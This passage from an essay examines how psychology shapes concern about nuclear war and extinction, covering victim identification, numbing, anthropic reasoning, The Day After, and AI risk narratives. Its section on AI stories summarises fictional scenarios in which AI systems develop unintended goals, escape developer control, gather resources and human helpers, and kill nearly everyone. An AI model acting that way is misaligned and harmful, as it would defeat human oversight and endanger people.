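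Identification and numbing affect how much people care about a harm, while availability affects how probable they think it is. A person can be deeply moved by Sumiteru Taniguchi's burned back and still think nuclear war very unlikely, or expect a nuclear war and feel little about the millions it would kill.

### A girl called Rokia

In 1987 the American public sent more than $700,000 to help "Baby Jessica", a child who had fallen into a well in Texas. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) studied this kind of generosity in *Sympathy and callousness*. They paid people on a university campus in Pennsylvania $5 for an unrelated survey, then handed them a letter inviting them to donate any of the money to the charity Save the Children.

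An experiment with 159 people compared three versions of a letter asking for donations. One had a photograph and a short description of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced severe hunger. Another contained only figures, such as the three million children short of food in Malawi and the 11 million people in Ethiopia who needed immediate help. The third combined the two. The average gift was $2.38 for Rokia alone, $1.14 for the statistics and $1.43 for both. Adding the figures to Rokia's story reduced the average gift by 40 per cent, although they showed that the need was much greater.

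The researchers think people quickly feel sympathy for one person, and that calculation can weaken this sympathy but cannot create it for a crowd. In another of their experiments, some participants first read a short lesson about people's tendency to favour identifiable victims. The lesson reduced gifts to Rokia from $2.83 to $1.36 but did not increase gifts in response to the statistics. Participants who solved arithmetic problems before reading the letter also gave less to Rokia than those who answered questions about their feelings.

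People may also give more to one girl because a few dollars can change her life but would do little for 11 million people. That does not explain why arithmetic about a moving object would reduce gifts to Rokia.

If these results were reliable, they would be a problem for the humanitarian conferences on nuclear weapons. People who heard Setsuko Thurlow describe her dying nephew might have cared less after they also heard the famine estimates.

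### When others repeated the experiment

But the identifiable victim effect looks much weaker in later research. A meta-analysis of 41 estimates from 22 experiments found an average correlation of only 0.05 between identifying a victim and the help people offered, which means identification accounts for about a quarter of one per cent of the variation in helping. The effect seemed reliable mainly when, as in the Rokia letter, people were asked to give money to help a single child who was shown in a photograph, lived in poverty and bore little blame for it. In one of the largest experiments, with 12,802 participants, the correlation was 0.004.

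Even the small average may be too high, because journals are more likely to publish experiments that find an effect. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, found signs of this bias in the same set of studies and put the corrected correlation at 0.002. They also ran their own version of the Rokia study and found no effect, with a margin of error that rules out one explaining much more than 0.3 per cent of the variation. The FLoRA Replication Atlas, an online register of repeated studies, lists this as the only attempt to replicate *Sympathy and callousness* and records it as a failure.

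A similar finding by the psychologists Kogut and Ritov has also failed to replicate. In 2005 they asked 120 people how much they would give towards an expensive drug for sick children, and people offered the most when the appeal was for one child with a name and a face. When other researchers repeated this with 1,835 Americans, neither identifying the children nor asking for one child instead of eight made a detectable difference. Real money might have produced a different result, since the Americans only imagined giving away $5, but the gifts in the 2005 experiment were also imaginary.

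*The elusive power of the individual victim* also found no difference between charitable appeals about one victim and appeals about many. Some experiments on policy have even found that stories about individuals win less support for government help than statistics do. Those experiments are closer to the case of a weapons treaty, which depends on support for a policy rather than on donations.

Campaigners therefore have little reason to rely on the identifiable victim effect, or to worry that adding a death toll will weaken a survivor's testimony. Vivid information can still change opinion. The descriptions that Koch and Wells showed to Americans named no victim, yet they roughly halved approval of a nuclear strike.

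### How feeling flattens

Psychic numbing means that each additional death adds less feeling than the one before. Psychologists draw this as a curve on a graph, with the number of deaths along the bottom and the strength of people's feeling up the side. The curve rises steeply over the first few deaths and then flattens, whereas it would be a straight line if every death counted equally. The curve comes from prospect theory, a model of how people judge gains and losses.

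Suppose, purely as an illustration, that feeling grows with the square root of the number of deaths:

*feeling* = √*deaths*

A hundred deaths produce 10 units of feeling and ten thousand produce 100, so a hundredfold increase in deaths feels only ten times worse. Going from 100,000 deaths to two million multiplies the deaths by 20 but the feeling by only about 4.5.

The curve also implies that people value the same rescue less when more people are in danger. If 8,000 soldiers are in danger, saving all of them removes about 89 units. If 20,000 are in danger, saving 8,000 removes only about 32. People may also judge a rescue by the share of victims it saves. *Numbing or sensitization?*, by Ziano, Xiao and colleagues, describes a 1997 experiment in which people preferred saving 4,500 lives out of 11,000 to saving 4,500 out of 250,000, though psychologists have since questioned that result.

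Some researchers make the stronger claim that concern eventually falls as the number of victims grows, so that people care less about a group than about one person. Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014), in *Compassion Fade*, found that compassion may start to decline with the second victim. They could reverse the decline by describing several people as a single unit. *Helping one or helping many?*, a meta-analysis of 13,259 people, suggests that people also help less as the group of victims grows.

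The experiment with 1,835 Americans is evidence against this stronger claim, because participants offered about as much for eight children as for one. But it fits the weaker claim that concern does not grow in proportion to the number of victims. The weaker claim is better supported, and it also fits the surveys in which Americans barely distinguished between nuclear strikes with very different death tolls.

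### 100,000 deaths or two million

Slovic and colleagues (2026), in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, studied in more detail how numbers affect nuclear choices. In autumn 2024 they gave each of 2,957 American adults one of 14 versions of Sagan and Valentino's Iran war scenario. The United States was expected to win in every version. In 12 versions, continuing the ground war would kill American troops, from 100 to 40,000 depending on the version. The other two mentioned political damage instead of deaths. The alternative was a nuclear strike that would kill either 100,000 or two million Iranian civilians and, in most versions, prevent all further American deaths.

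When the scenario did not mention American deaths, 13.8 per cent chose the smaller strike and 14.8 per cent the larger. When 40,000 American lives were at stake, these shares rose to 50 and 35.9 per cent. Even with 100 at stake, more than a fifth of participants preferred a nuclear strike.

Whether the strike would kill 100,000 Iranians or two million made little difference to participants until the American toll reached 8,000. Numbing cannot fully explain this, because participants clearly responded to the number of American deaths. They seem to have cared first about American losses and considered the Iranian toll mainly as something to weigh against them. One participant wrote that trading 100,000 foreigners for 40,000 Americans was "ok".

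Sympathy for the soldiers could therefore increase support for killing civilians. Women were more likely than men to choose a nuclear strike whenever the scenario gave a number for American deaths, but less likely when it didn't. The researchers think women were more concerned about protecting the troops. Participants with the most punitive views on subjects such as the death penalty were almost five times as likely to support a strike as those with the least punitive views.

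Slovic and colleagues also tested the value curve directly. Support was lower for a strike that reduced American deaths from 20,000 to 12,000 than for one that reduced them from 8,000 to zero, as the curve predicts. But people may value a complete rescue for its own sake, so this result does not prove that the curve is right.

Later in the survey, everyone could choose between the ground war, the smaller strike and the larger one. The researchers expected the larger strike to make the smaller one look better, as an inflated sticker price makes a car salesman's offer look like a good deal. The results were mixed:

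| Strike shown first | Chose a nuclear strike at first | Chose either strike when shown both | Chose the smaller strike when shown both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 deaths | 31.6% | 32.2% | 28.2% |
| Two million deaths | 27.6% | 40.0% | 34.9% |

Total support hardly changed among people who saw the smaller strike first and were then given a deadlier option. It rose among those who saw the larger strike first and then a less deadly one. Of them, 169 who had refused to kill two million civilians were willing to kill 100,000, a choice one participant described as "kind of like a bargain".

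Both groups ended up with the same three options, but people who had seen the larger strike first were almost seven percentage points more likely to choose the smaller one. With about 1,200 people in each group, this difference is unlikely to be chance. A worse option made the smaller strike more acceptable, but mainly when people had considered the worse option first.

The comparison also shows that people are not completely numb to large numbers, since very few chose to kill two million civilians when they could kill 100,000 instead. As in *Too Brutal for War*, the death toll mattered a great deal when people saw their options side by side. Comparisons can therefore help explain the scale of a catastrophe, but they can also make a smaller massacre look humane.

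Slovic and colleagues recommend that any list of nuclear options for a president include genuine non-nuclear ones. This is sensible but would not be enough, since participants in their studies could always choose the ground war and up to half still chose the bomb.

### The photograph of Alan Kurdi

On 2 September 2015 a three-year-old Syrian boy, Alan Kurdi, drowned while his family was trying to cross from Turkey to Greece. A photograph of his body lying face down on a Turkish beach reached more than 20 million people on social media and was on front pages around the world the next day. By then the war in Syria had killed an estimated 250,000 people.

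The Swedish Red Cross had opened a fund for Syrian refugees a month earlier, so its records show what happened before and after the photograph appeared:

| Period | Average donations per day (Swedish kronor) |
|---|---|
| Week before the photograph | 34,284 |
| First week after | 1,908,437 |
| Second week after | 404,626 |
| Sixth week after | 57,990 |

Donations rose about 55-fold in a week, then fell by almost four-fifths the following week. By the sixth week they were no longer statistically different from their level before the photograph. The need had not fallen, since between 36,000 and 40,000 refugees a month sought asylum in Sweden throughout the period.

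The records show unusually clearly how quickly attention faded, but less clearly what caused the attention. The photograph came with a surge of news about refugees, and there was no comparable country where people read the news without seeing the picture. Also, the case is famous because the photograph had such a large effect, whereas little seemed to change when newspapers later published other moving pictures of refugee children.

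*Brain imaging evidence for why we are numbed by numbers* contrasts the reaction to Kurdi's death with the much weaker response when 700 refugees drowned in May 2016. The difference is consistent with numbing, but many people may have been tired of the subject by then.

Some of the response lasted. The number of people signing up for monthly donations to the Swedish Red Cross rose from 106 in August to 1,061 in September, and hardly any of them had cancelled by January. They had signed up while they were still moved, and kept giving without seeing another photograph. The Japanese petition campaign after the *Lucky Dragon* incident also led to organisations that outlasted the alarm. Images may have their greatest effect when people can immediately join or sign something that will last.

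### Events with no examples to recall

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the availability heuristic in the early 1970s. In one of their experiments, people thought English words were more likely to start with K than to have K as their third letter. The opposite is true, but words are easier to think of by their first letter.

Judging how common an event is by how easily it comes to mind often works, because common events are usually easier to remember. But this can mislead people when a photograph or a recent news story makes a rare event memorable, and it offers little guidance about events that have never happened.

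Most people alive today were born after 1945 and have no memory of a nuclear attack. A survivor's testimony could make another attack easier to imagine and so seem more likely. But people can also recall eighty years of crises that ended without a nuclear attack and conclude that the danger is small. Success in avoiding nuclear war could therefore weaken the fear that helps to prevent it. This is an inference from experiments on everyday judgements, and nobody has shown how much these effects influence beliefs about nuclear war.

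Catastrophic AI harm has not happened, so people have to rely on forecasts, and a larger forecast may not worry them more. Suppose one disaster has a 1 per cent chance of killing 100 million people, and another has a 0.1 per cent chance of killing four billion. The expected deaths, meaning the chance multiplied by the number killed, are one million for the first and four million for the second. If concern grows with the square root of deaths, and people weigh it by the chance of the disaster, the first produces 100 units of concern and the second only about 63, despite having four times the expected deaths.

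People can still become alarmed about a harm with no identifiable victims, as parents did in the 1950s about strontium-90 in their children's milk.

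## Extinction leaves no survivors to testify

The parents who feared strontium-90 were alive to protest about it, but human extinction would leave nobody to testify, publish photographs or build a memorial. The historical evidence is also skewed, because people can only look back on a history they survived, and finding no catastrophe in it may make them overconfident. Motivating people to act is harder too, because campaigners can never call on a survivor of human extinction.

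### The anthropic shadow

In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) use the title phrase for catastrophes that we could not find evidence of in Earth's recent past, because we would not be here if they had happened.

Suppose a catastrophe had probability *P* of happening in some past period, and observers had a chance *Q* of surviving it. A history without the catastrophe has probability 1 − *P*, and a history with both the catastrophe and survivors has probability *PQ*. In all other histories nobody is left to look back. Among the histories that contain observers, the share with a catastrophe is therefore

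*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*)

Their example is an enormous volcanic eruption with *P* = 0.5 and *Q* = 0.1, which gives 0.05 / 0.55, or about 0.09. Out of 1,000 planets like Earth, 500 would have no eruption, 50 would have one that some people survive, and 450 would have one that kills everyone. Of the 550 planets that still have inhabitants, only one in 11 has had an eruption. Inhabitants who took that share as the probability of an eruption would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5.

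The error grows as the event becomes deadlier. If *Q* is zero, no observer finds such an event in their past, however common it is. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that the historical record should give us no confidence about disasters that would certainly kill everyone.

They apply the argument mainly to natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. The eruption of Toba in Sumatra about 74,000 years ago may have reduced humanity to roughly a thousand people, though archaeologists have since questioned this. Evidence from beyond Earth can reduce the bias. For example, astronomers can search for dangerous asteroids directly instead of counting old craters.

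The argument also applies to a well-known case for the safety of particle accelerators. In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees pointed out that cosmic rays had struck the Earth and Moon for billions of years, at higher energies than accelerators reach, without destroying them. Ćirković and colleagues object that nobody could have observed any other outcome. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, had already avoided this difficulty by considering when Earth formed. If planet-destroying events were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early. Earth formed fairly late, which suggests that such events are rare.

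### Does survival count as evidence?

Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that the inference from the shadow is mistaken, because long survival is evidence that the danger is low.

Suppose a planet still has inhabitants after 22 periods and two eruptions, and that each eruption had a 10 per cent chance of leaving survivors. The chance of an eruption in each period could be one in two, making the planet dangerous, or one in 11, making it safer. A dangerous planet has only about two chances in a million of still having inhabitants after 22 periods, compared with 15 per cent for a safer one. Survival therefore favours the safer planet by almost 80,000 to one. The two eruptions favour the dangerous planet, because they are about 15 times as likely on a dangerous planet that survived as on a safer planet that survived. Taken together, the evidence favours the safer planet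 by about 5,000 to one, so the inhabitants can treat the observed rate of one in 11 as roughly the true rate.

Thomas thinks belief in the shadow comes from base-rate neglect, the mistake of considering the latest evidence while forgetting how probable something already was. The formula correctly predicts what survivors would see for a known level of danger. But survivors have to estimate the danger from what they have seen, which is a different calculation.

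An analogy with fishing makes the shadow seem more persuasive than it is. Someone whose net has six-inch holes learns nothing about small fish by catching only large ones. But the size of the holes normally has nothing to do with what lives in the pond, whereas a planet's chance of having inhabitants depends on how dangerous it is. Thomas also imagines Jill, a Martian who studies Earth's history and would have survived any eruption there. She has the same facts about Earth's volcanoes as Jack, who lives on Earth, so they should reach the same estimate of the risk, even though Jack could not have seen a fatal eruption.

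Defenders of the shadow can dispute Thomas's assumption that Jill can treat an eruption like a coin toss and match her confidence to the known odds. On some theories of how people should reason about their own existence, she also has to consider how many people each possible history contains. Learning which person she is would then favour histories with fewer people, and so make fatal disasters more probable than the odds alone suggest. Thomas replies that ordinary reasoning about chance should not depend on such puzzles, but acknowledges that philosophers disagree about this. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) also treats one person's survival as some evidence that a large share of humanity survived.

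Survival can still teach people very little about a danger that needs several things to go wrong at once. In a discussion of *Anthropically Blind*, an essay that also rejects the shadow, one participant imagined a game in which a player dies only if every coin lands on the wrong side. Suppose there are two fair coins, heads is the wrong side, and the player has seen each coin land on heads but never both together. The chance of two heads in the next round is still one in four, however many rounds the player has survived. The essay's author agreed with the calculation but replied that it would be the same if two heads won the player a diamond, so the result has nothing to do with the player's death.

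Thomas has the stronger argument about volcanoes. But a record without catastrophe can be weak evidence simply because it is short. Eighty years without a nuclear war would not be surprising even if the yearly risk were 1 per cent. The record for advanced AI is much shorter, and the systems keep changing. Ćirković and colleagues themselves say that people can generally learn little from Earth's deep history about dangers that people create.

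### Anders, Jonas and Schell

Even a good estimate of the danger may not move anyone to act. The philosopher Günther Anders thought technology had outgrown the imagination of the people who use it. He called this the "Promethean gap", an idea that Fuchs's *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology* places at the centre of Anders's work. In the magazine *Against the Current*, Dawsey quotes Anders's 1956 remark that people could make hydrogen bombs but could not sufficiently imagine the consequences. Anders added that "our capacity to feel, likewise, limps behind our deed."

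Anders's account of feeling resembles the idea of psychic numbing, though his claim was philosophical and he had no experiments to support it. Compact's *Günther Anders, the Philosopher at the End of the World* stresses that he blamed the ordinary limits of the mind, which better morals would not remove and which had caused no trouble until people could kill millions in a moment.

In February 1959 Anders taught a two-day seminar on the moral problems of the atomic age at the Free University of Berlin. His students asked for something to discuss afterwards, and he gave them a set of theses, according to the Spanish translation, *Tesis para la Era Atómica*. He wanted people to work at being afraid. The Brooklyn Rail's *Welcome to the Anderscene* (2024) quotes him urging them to "have the courage to be afraid" and to frighten their neighbours too.

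He also wrote a parable about mourning in advance. Noah has failed to persuade anyone that a flood is coming, so he puts on mourning clothes and goes into the street. When people ask who has died, he tells them that they have, and that it happened tomorrow. That evening a carpenter and a roofer come to help him build the ark, hoping to make his story false. But Noah knows the flood is coming because God has told him, while a modern forecaster would first have to convince people that the forecast was sound.

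Fear does not necessarily produce restraint either. In the 1950s fear of Soviet bombs helped justify building more American ones.

Hans Jonas, another philosopher, argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) that people have a duty to imagine the harm their technology could do. In his view, they must first work out its distant effects, then make themselves feel an appropriate fear. People who have suffered a harm don't need such a duty, because they already feel that fear. Jonas thought that imagining a loss would teach people what they valued. He also wanted governments to give more weight to bad forecasts than to good ones when humanity's survival was at stake.

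This rule is clear enough when one choice risks extinction and the other risks only lost profit. It helps much less with nuclear deterrence, because supporters and opponents both forecast a catastrophe if the other side's policy is adopted, and the rule does not show which forecast is right.

Jonathan Schell brought the subject to a large audience. In February 1982 *The New Yorker*, which had published Hersey's "Hiroshima", serialised his book *The Fate of the Earth*. Unlike Hersey, Schell had no survivors to interview, so he relied on scientific evidence about fire, radiation and damage to the ozone layer. He conceded that nobody could be certain a nuclear war would cause extinction, but argued that we had no right to risk it.

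Schell also distinguished the deaths of everyone alive from the loss of everyone who would otherwise have been born. The unborn would not suffer, and no one would remain to miss them. He thought this made extinction unusually hard to think about, because people normally understand a death partly through those who mourn it. The book became a bestseller, and in June 1982 about a million people demonstrated against nuclear weapons in New York. But the campaign to freeze the arms race had started two years earlier, so it is hard to say how many of the demonstrators Schell had persuaded.

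### Four-fifths of humanity, or all of it

*Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008) uses psychology to explain why people might neglect these risks. One example is that people living on flood plains refuse flood insurance even when it is heavily subsidised. A 1962 study described them as "very much prisoners of their experience". They struggled to imagine a flood that had never happened, and the worst flood they remembered seemed to limit how large a loss they prepared for.

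Survivors' testimony might have a similar effect. The bombing of Hiroshima is the worst nuclear attack most people can picture, and the city is now thriving. People who judge nuclear war by Hiroshima could badly underestimate a war fought with thousands of larger weapons.

Yudkowsky also believes people think differently about extinction. He says that people who would never hurt a child hear about it and say that perhaps humanity does not deserve to survive. He is describing conversations and does not say how common the reaction is.

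Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The psychology of existential risk*, tested people's judgements more systematically. Their 2,507 participants were members of the British and American publics and British students. The central comparison, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, had three outcomes:

- There is no catastrophe.
- A catastrophe immediately kills 80 per cent of the world's population.
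- A catastrophe immediately kills everyone.

Participants judged which was greater, the difference between the first two outcomes or the difference between the last two. Those who chose the second difference were counted as finding extinction uniquely bad. Parfit held this view because extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, 2019) reports that researchers concerned about extinction commonly agree with him. Participants thought extinction needed to be prevented, but only about 23 per cent found it uniquely bad in the basic version.

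Their answer makes sense if only immediate deaths count. In a world of eight billion people, the smaller catastrophe kills 6.4 billion, and extinction kills another 1.6 billion. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focused on these deaths and the suffering involved. More participants found extinction uniquely bad when the victims were an animal species, when the catastrophe caused less direct harm, when the researchers asked them to consider the long-term consequences, or when survival would have led to a utopian future.

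Survivor testimony draws attention to death and suffering, so it could strengthen the wish to prevent a catastrophe without making extinction seem different from other disasters. This may not matter for nuclear war, since avoiding the war prevents both the suffering and any extinction that might follow. It would matter for a proposal to build refuges where a few thousand people could survive and rebuild, because such refuges would hardly change the immediate death toll and would mainly benefit people not yet born.

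### Testimony by proxy

Most witnesses to mass killing speak partly for others. The Italian writer Primo Levi, who survived Auschwitz, argued that survivors were not the complete witnesses, because those who had experienced the worst had not come back, and that survivors spoke by proxy in their place. Hiroshima's memory keepers speak in turn for survivors, repeating what a survivor has told them. With extinction, a proxy would have to speak before the event, with no witness to learn from.

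Survivors of smaller catastrophes are the most credible stand-ins for witnesses to extinction. They can truthfully describe injuries, hunger and the collapse of medical care, and warn that a larger disaster would involve more of the same. But they can't say from experience what happens when no outside help arrives. Even Hiroshima was eventually reached by relief workers from cities that were still standing. A lasting loss of human control to AI could leave many people alive. Those survivors could testify to what had happened, but people might no longer have the power to act on their testimony.

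Witnesses of near misses can describe how close a system came to failing. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a missile warning to be false in 1983, could describe what his instruments showed and why he doubted them. He could not know what his superiors would have done if he had reported a real attack, so we cannot work out the probability of war from his testimony. One listener may also conclude that a single man's judgement prevented a catastrophe, and another that the safeguards worked. Such accounts are still worth taking seriously, because if two safeguards have each failed separately, people know that both can fail, even though they have never seen them fail together.

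Speaking for future people is a stranger task. Since 2016, Wales has had a commissioner for future generations who advises public bodies on the long-term effects of their decisions. The commissioner can present evidence about what a policy will probably do, and argue that people born later will want clean water and good health as much as we do. But the commissioner has never met those people, and they will never exist if humanity dies out. Jonas tried to avoid this difficulty by arguing that we have a duty to make sure humanity continues, and that this duty doesn't require any particular unborn person to have a claim on us.

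Someone speaking for the future can honestly explain what extinction would prevent, but cannot promise that the future would be good. The survey found that describing the future as a utopia made people see extinction as uniquely bad, so campaigners will be tempted to promise one.

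## Films and written scenarios of catastrophes that have not happened

Film-makers and novelists can take the kind of scientific evidence Jonathan Schell used and invent the survivors he could not interview. Their audience gets vivid details about particular people, but no proof that the catastrophe is likely. Researchers studied one such film, *The Day After*, in unusual depth.

### *The Day After*

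The American network ABC broadcast *The Day After* on 20 November 1983. It follows a surgeon, a farming family, an airman and others in Kansas and Missouri as a crisis over Germany turns into nuclear war. Missiles destroy Kansas City, and by the end almost all the main characters are dead or dying. The film never makes clear which side fired first. According to the Television Academy's *Forty Years After*, more than 100 million of the country's 234 million people watched it.

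The writer based the script on factual sources, including Schell's book and a congressional report expressing doubt that civil defence plans would help much (Overpeck, 2012, *Remember! it's Only a Movie!*). The film also contradicted the Reagan administration. Thomas Jones, a Pentagon official, had suggested that people could survive in ditches covered with doors and earth, and that "if there are enough shovels to go around, everyone is going to make it".

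Both sides of the nuclear debate expected the film to change minds. Campaigners for a nuclear freeze (a mutual halt to the arms race) organised viewing parties and prepared local members for interviews. Supporters of deterrence worried that a frightened public would demand disarmament. The Defense Department offered to help with the production only if the script blamed the Soviet Union for the war, and the film-makers refused.

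President Reagan watched a tape of the film at Camp David six weeks before the broadcast. In his *Diary Entry* (1983) for 10 October, he called it "very effective" and said it "left me greatly depressed". He also wrote that the country had to do all it could to have a deterrent and to see that there was never a nuclear war. On 18 November he described the film as "'anti-nuke' propaganda" and wrote that his administration would "take it over" as an argument for its existing policy.

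Secretary of State George Shultz agreed on ABC immediately after the broadcast that the film showed nuclear war to be unacceptable, and said that American policy had rested on that idea for decades. Like Sumiteru Taniguchi's testimony, the film did not refute deterrence.

### What changed in the audience

Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed more than 50 studies of public attitudes, many of them about this film. Americans had usually imagined nuclear war in the abstract, as total ruin, and talked more about wrecked buildings than injured people. After the broadcast they were more pessimistic about shelters, food, medical care and their own chances of survival. They also thought about nuclear war more often, but this faded after several weeks.

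Researchers surveyed national samples, towns and classrooms, from minutes to months after the broadcast, and found no measurable effect on viewers' attitudes to arms control or defence spending.

Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, used the tightest timing. They telephoned random national samples of Americans before and after the broadcast on the same evening, which left little time for other news to affect the answers. Views on armaments and nuclear war did not shift, but support for Reagan rose. However, the film had been publicized for weeks, so people in the first survey had already heard a lot about it, and the comparison could have missed any effect of that publicity.

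Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the film's broadcast and again afterwards. People became less confident that their own political actions could help prevent a nuclear war and had less desire to survive one, but more of them intended to take part in anti-nuclear activities. Many of these changes also appeared in people who had not watched, so the controversy around the film probably contributed, though other events that autumn may have too.

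Fiske had found no effect on people's confidence in political action, so the evidence conflicts on this point. That confidence matters because the anti-nuclear activists in her review differed from other people mainly in thinking often about nuclear war and believing that citizens could help prevent it. A film that makes people think about a disaster but feel powerless may discourage as many potential activists as it recruits.

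There are reasons not to dismiss the film because of these results. About 77 per cent of Americans already supported a mutual freeze, which left little room for an increase, and the film recommended no policy. The lack of change also doesn't seem to be due to the film being fiction, though the evidence is limited. Fiske compares it with a study of the 1970 documentary made from the seized Japanese footage of real victims. The documentary made viewers more anxious and less keen to survive a nuclear war, but it did not change their policy preferences either.

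A later ABC series, *Amerika*, depicted Soviet troops occupying the United States under a United Nations flag. William Adams, who had worked on the same-evening survey, also polled its viewers. The Ethics and Public Policy Center (1987) reports that 49 per cent of his sample thought the UN was doing a good job before the series, and 50 per cent afterwards.

### Did the film change Reagan's mind?

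A film can influence policy without affecting the public if it affects the president. Nicholas Meyer, who directed *The Day After*, says of Reagan, "I changed his mind." Craig (2023) claims more cautiously that the events of autumn 1983, including the film, led to a stark reversal in Reagan's rhetoric and policy. Reagan did adopt a more conciliatory tone towards the Soviet Union in a speech in January 1984, three months after he saw the film.

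But Reagan had already expressed some of the views that people credit to the film. In November 1981 he proposed eliminating American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, and in April 1982 he said in a radio address that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". According to the Television Academy's account, the film made him question his belief that such a war was winnable, but his diary entry about the film does not mention this change.

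Reagan also had a briefing on America's nuclear war plan that autumn, which he called "a most sobering experience" in his diary entry of 18 November. He also wrote that the Soviets were so "paranoid about being attacked" that someone ought to tell them the United States had no such intention. This attitude was behind the January speech, and he recorded it on the same day that he called the film propaganda. He was also about to run for re-election amid large anti-nuclear protests.

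Overpeck finds no immediate effect on Reagan's foreign policy. The United States went ahead with new missiles in Europe, and Reagan hurried research on a shield against Soviet missiles. The treaty abolishing intermediate-range missiles, which Meyer's admirers credit to the film, came four years later, after Mikhail Gorbachev had taken power in Moscow. The National Security Archive (2016) traces the treaty to Gorbachev's proposal of January 1986 to abolish all nuclear weapons by 2000, which Reagan welcomed. Wittner, in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, gives much of the credit to critics of the arms race. Most likely the film strengthened an aversion Reagan already had, and Gorbachev gave him a chance to act on it.

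Scientific models may have mattered as much as drama. Three weeks before *The Day After* aired, Carl Sagan and other scientists announced their theory of nuclear winter, the cooling caused by soot, which speakers at the Oslo conference discussed thirty years later. Gorbachev later said this research had been a great stimulus to him, although leaders may misremember what moved them. The BBC film *Threads* (1984) used the theory in its story of Sheffield, England, over the thirteen years after a nuclear war.

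### *A House of Dynamite*

In Kathryn Bigelow's film *A House of Dynamite* (2025), a single missile of unknown origin is heading for Chicago, and American officials have less than twenty minutes to respond. Two interceptors fail to stop it. The film ends without revealing what the president decides.

The Pentagon objected to the film's portrayal of the interceptors. Its Missile Defense Agency wrote in an internal memo, obtained by Bloomberg, that real interceptors had "displayed a 100% accuracy rate in testing for more than a decade". All four interception tests since 2014 had succeeded, but the success rate since the programme's first tests in 1999 was a little under 60 per cent, close to the 61 per cent that a character quotes in the film. Critics add that the military knows a good deal about the target before each test.

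This dispute was about a fact that people could check, unlike the argument over *The Day After*. A story can be useful even if it changes no one's opinion of nuclear weapons, because officials who object to it have to produce their evidence.

### Three stories about AI

Viewers of *The Day After* already knew that nuclear weapons had destroyed two cities, but writers who describe catastrophic AI harm have to persuade readers that it is possible before they can make it vivid.

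Of the scenarios in this section, *Slaughterbots* (2017) is the closest to existing technology. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, made the short film with the computer scientist Stuart Russell. An executive demonstrates a palm-sized drone that recognises a face and fires an explosive charge into the skull. Unknown attackers then use swarms of these drones to kill American politicians and student activists. Campaigners showed the film to diplomats in Geneva in November 2017, during UN talks on autonomous weapons.

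The defence analyst Paul Scharre replied that the film's story depended on several doubtful assumptions: that governments would mass-produce such drones to kill crowds, that nobody would develop a defence, and that terrorists could obtain them in large numbers. Russell and three colleagues published a rebuttal, so the film at least led to a debate about specific assumptions.

*AI 2027* (2025), by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, is a month-by-month scenario in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, uses AI systems to speed up AI research while competing with China. The systems develop goals that their makers did not intend. In one of the scenario's two endings, the race continues and AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the other, the company slows down and regains control of its systems, which leaves enormous power with a small group of people.

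Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read the scenario. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI development if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause. His answer resembled Reagan's first response to *The Day After*, in that both men took the warning seriously but still thought first about their rival.

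*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is mainly an argument, with a story in the middle. In the story, an AI called Sable escapes its developers' control, gathers money and human helpers, and releases an engineered disease. Yudkowsky and Soares do not present these events as a forecast, and compare the problem to playing a much stronger chess program, where you can predict that you will lose but not the moves that will beat you. The book became a bestseller. It calls for an international ban on building AI systems more capable than humans, which no government has adopted.

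### Experiments on AI narratives

Critics say such stories distract people from the harm AI is already doing. An essay in The Wire Science suggests that companies find it easier to warn about a hypothetical threat than to deal with the harm they already cause others.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe draw the public's attention away from the immediate harms of AI. In three survey experiments with 10,800 people, participants read news headlines about AI causing a catastrophe, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. The catastrophe headlines raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. In every group, people worried more about these immediate harms than about catastrophe.

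That is good evidence against the claim that one fear replaces the other in people's minds. It does not address the complaint about companies, because legislators and journalists have limited time and may focus on one danger and neglect another even if the public worries about both. A headline is also much shorter and less vivid than a film or a book.

Two studies from 2026 found that reading or hearing about AI risk can quickly change people's views of it. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* found that explicitly risk-focused texts shifted opinion within one session, while describing AI in human terms made almost no difference. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* surveyed the audience before and after a talk and discussion at Harvard. The median estimate of the risk from advanced AI developed unimpeded rose from 50 to 70 per cent, and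 the people who knew least about the subject beforehand changed their estimates most. But the audience had chosen to attend, and there was no comparison group. A repeat survey would be needed to see whether the change lasted longer than the few weeks that *The Day After* stayed on people's minds.

People also respond to how close a danger feels. *The As-If Machine* (2026) tested a tool that helps people write stories about how a distant policy risk would affect their own lives. An AI system suggests details, which they can accept or reject. The stories made the risks feel closer than a standard written scenario did. The paper warns that this could distract people from political causes, and that the same technique could be used to manipulate them.

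People may respond more to harms close to their own lives than to the scale of a catastrophe. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and cannot see themselves in the story. In their tests, messages about nearer harms, to jobs, relationships and mental health, did better. The researchers work for advocacy and campaign organisations, which gives them practical knowledge of the problem but also an interest in what the tests find. A campaign about jobs may also win support for policies that do little to prevent a catastrophe.

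### One story out of many

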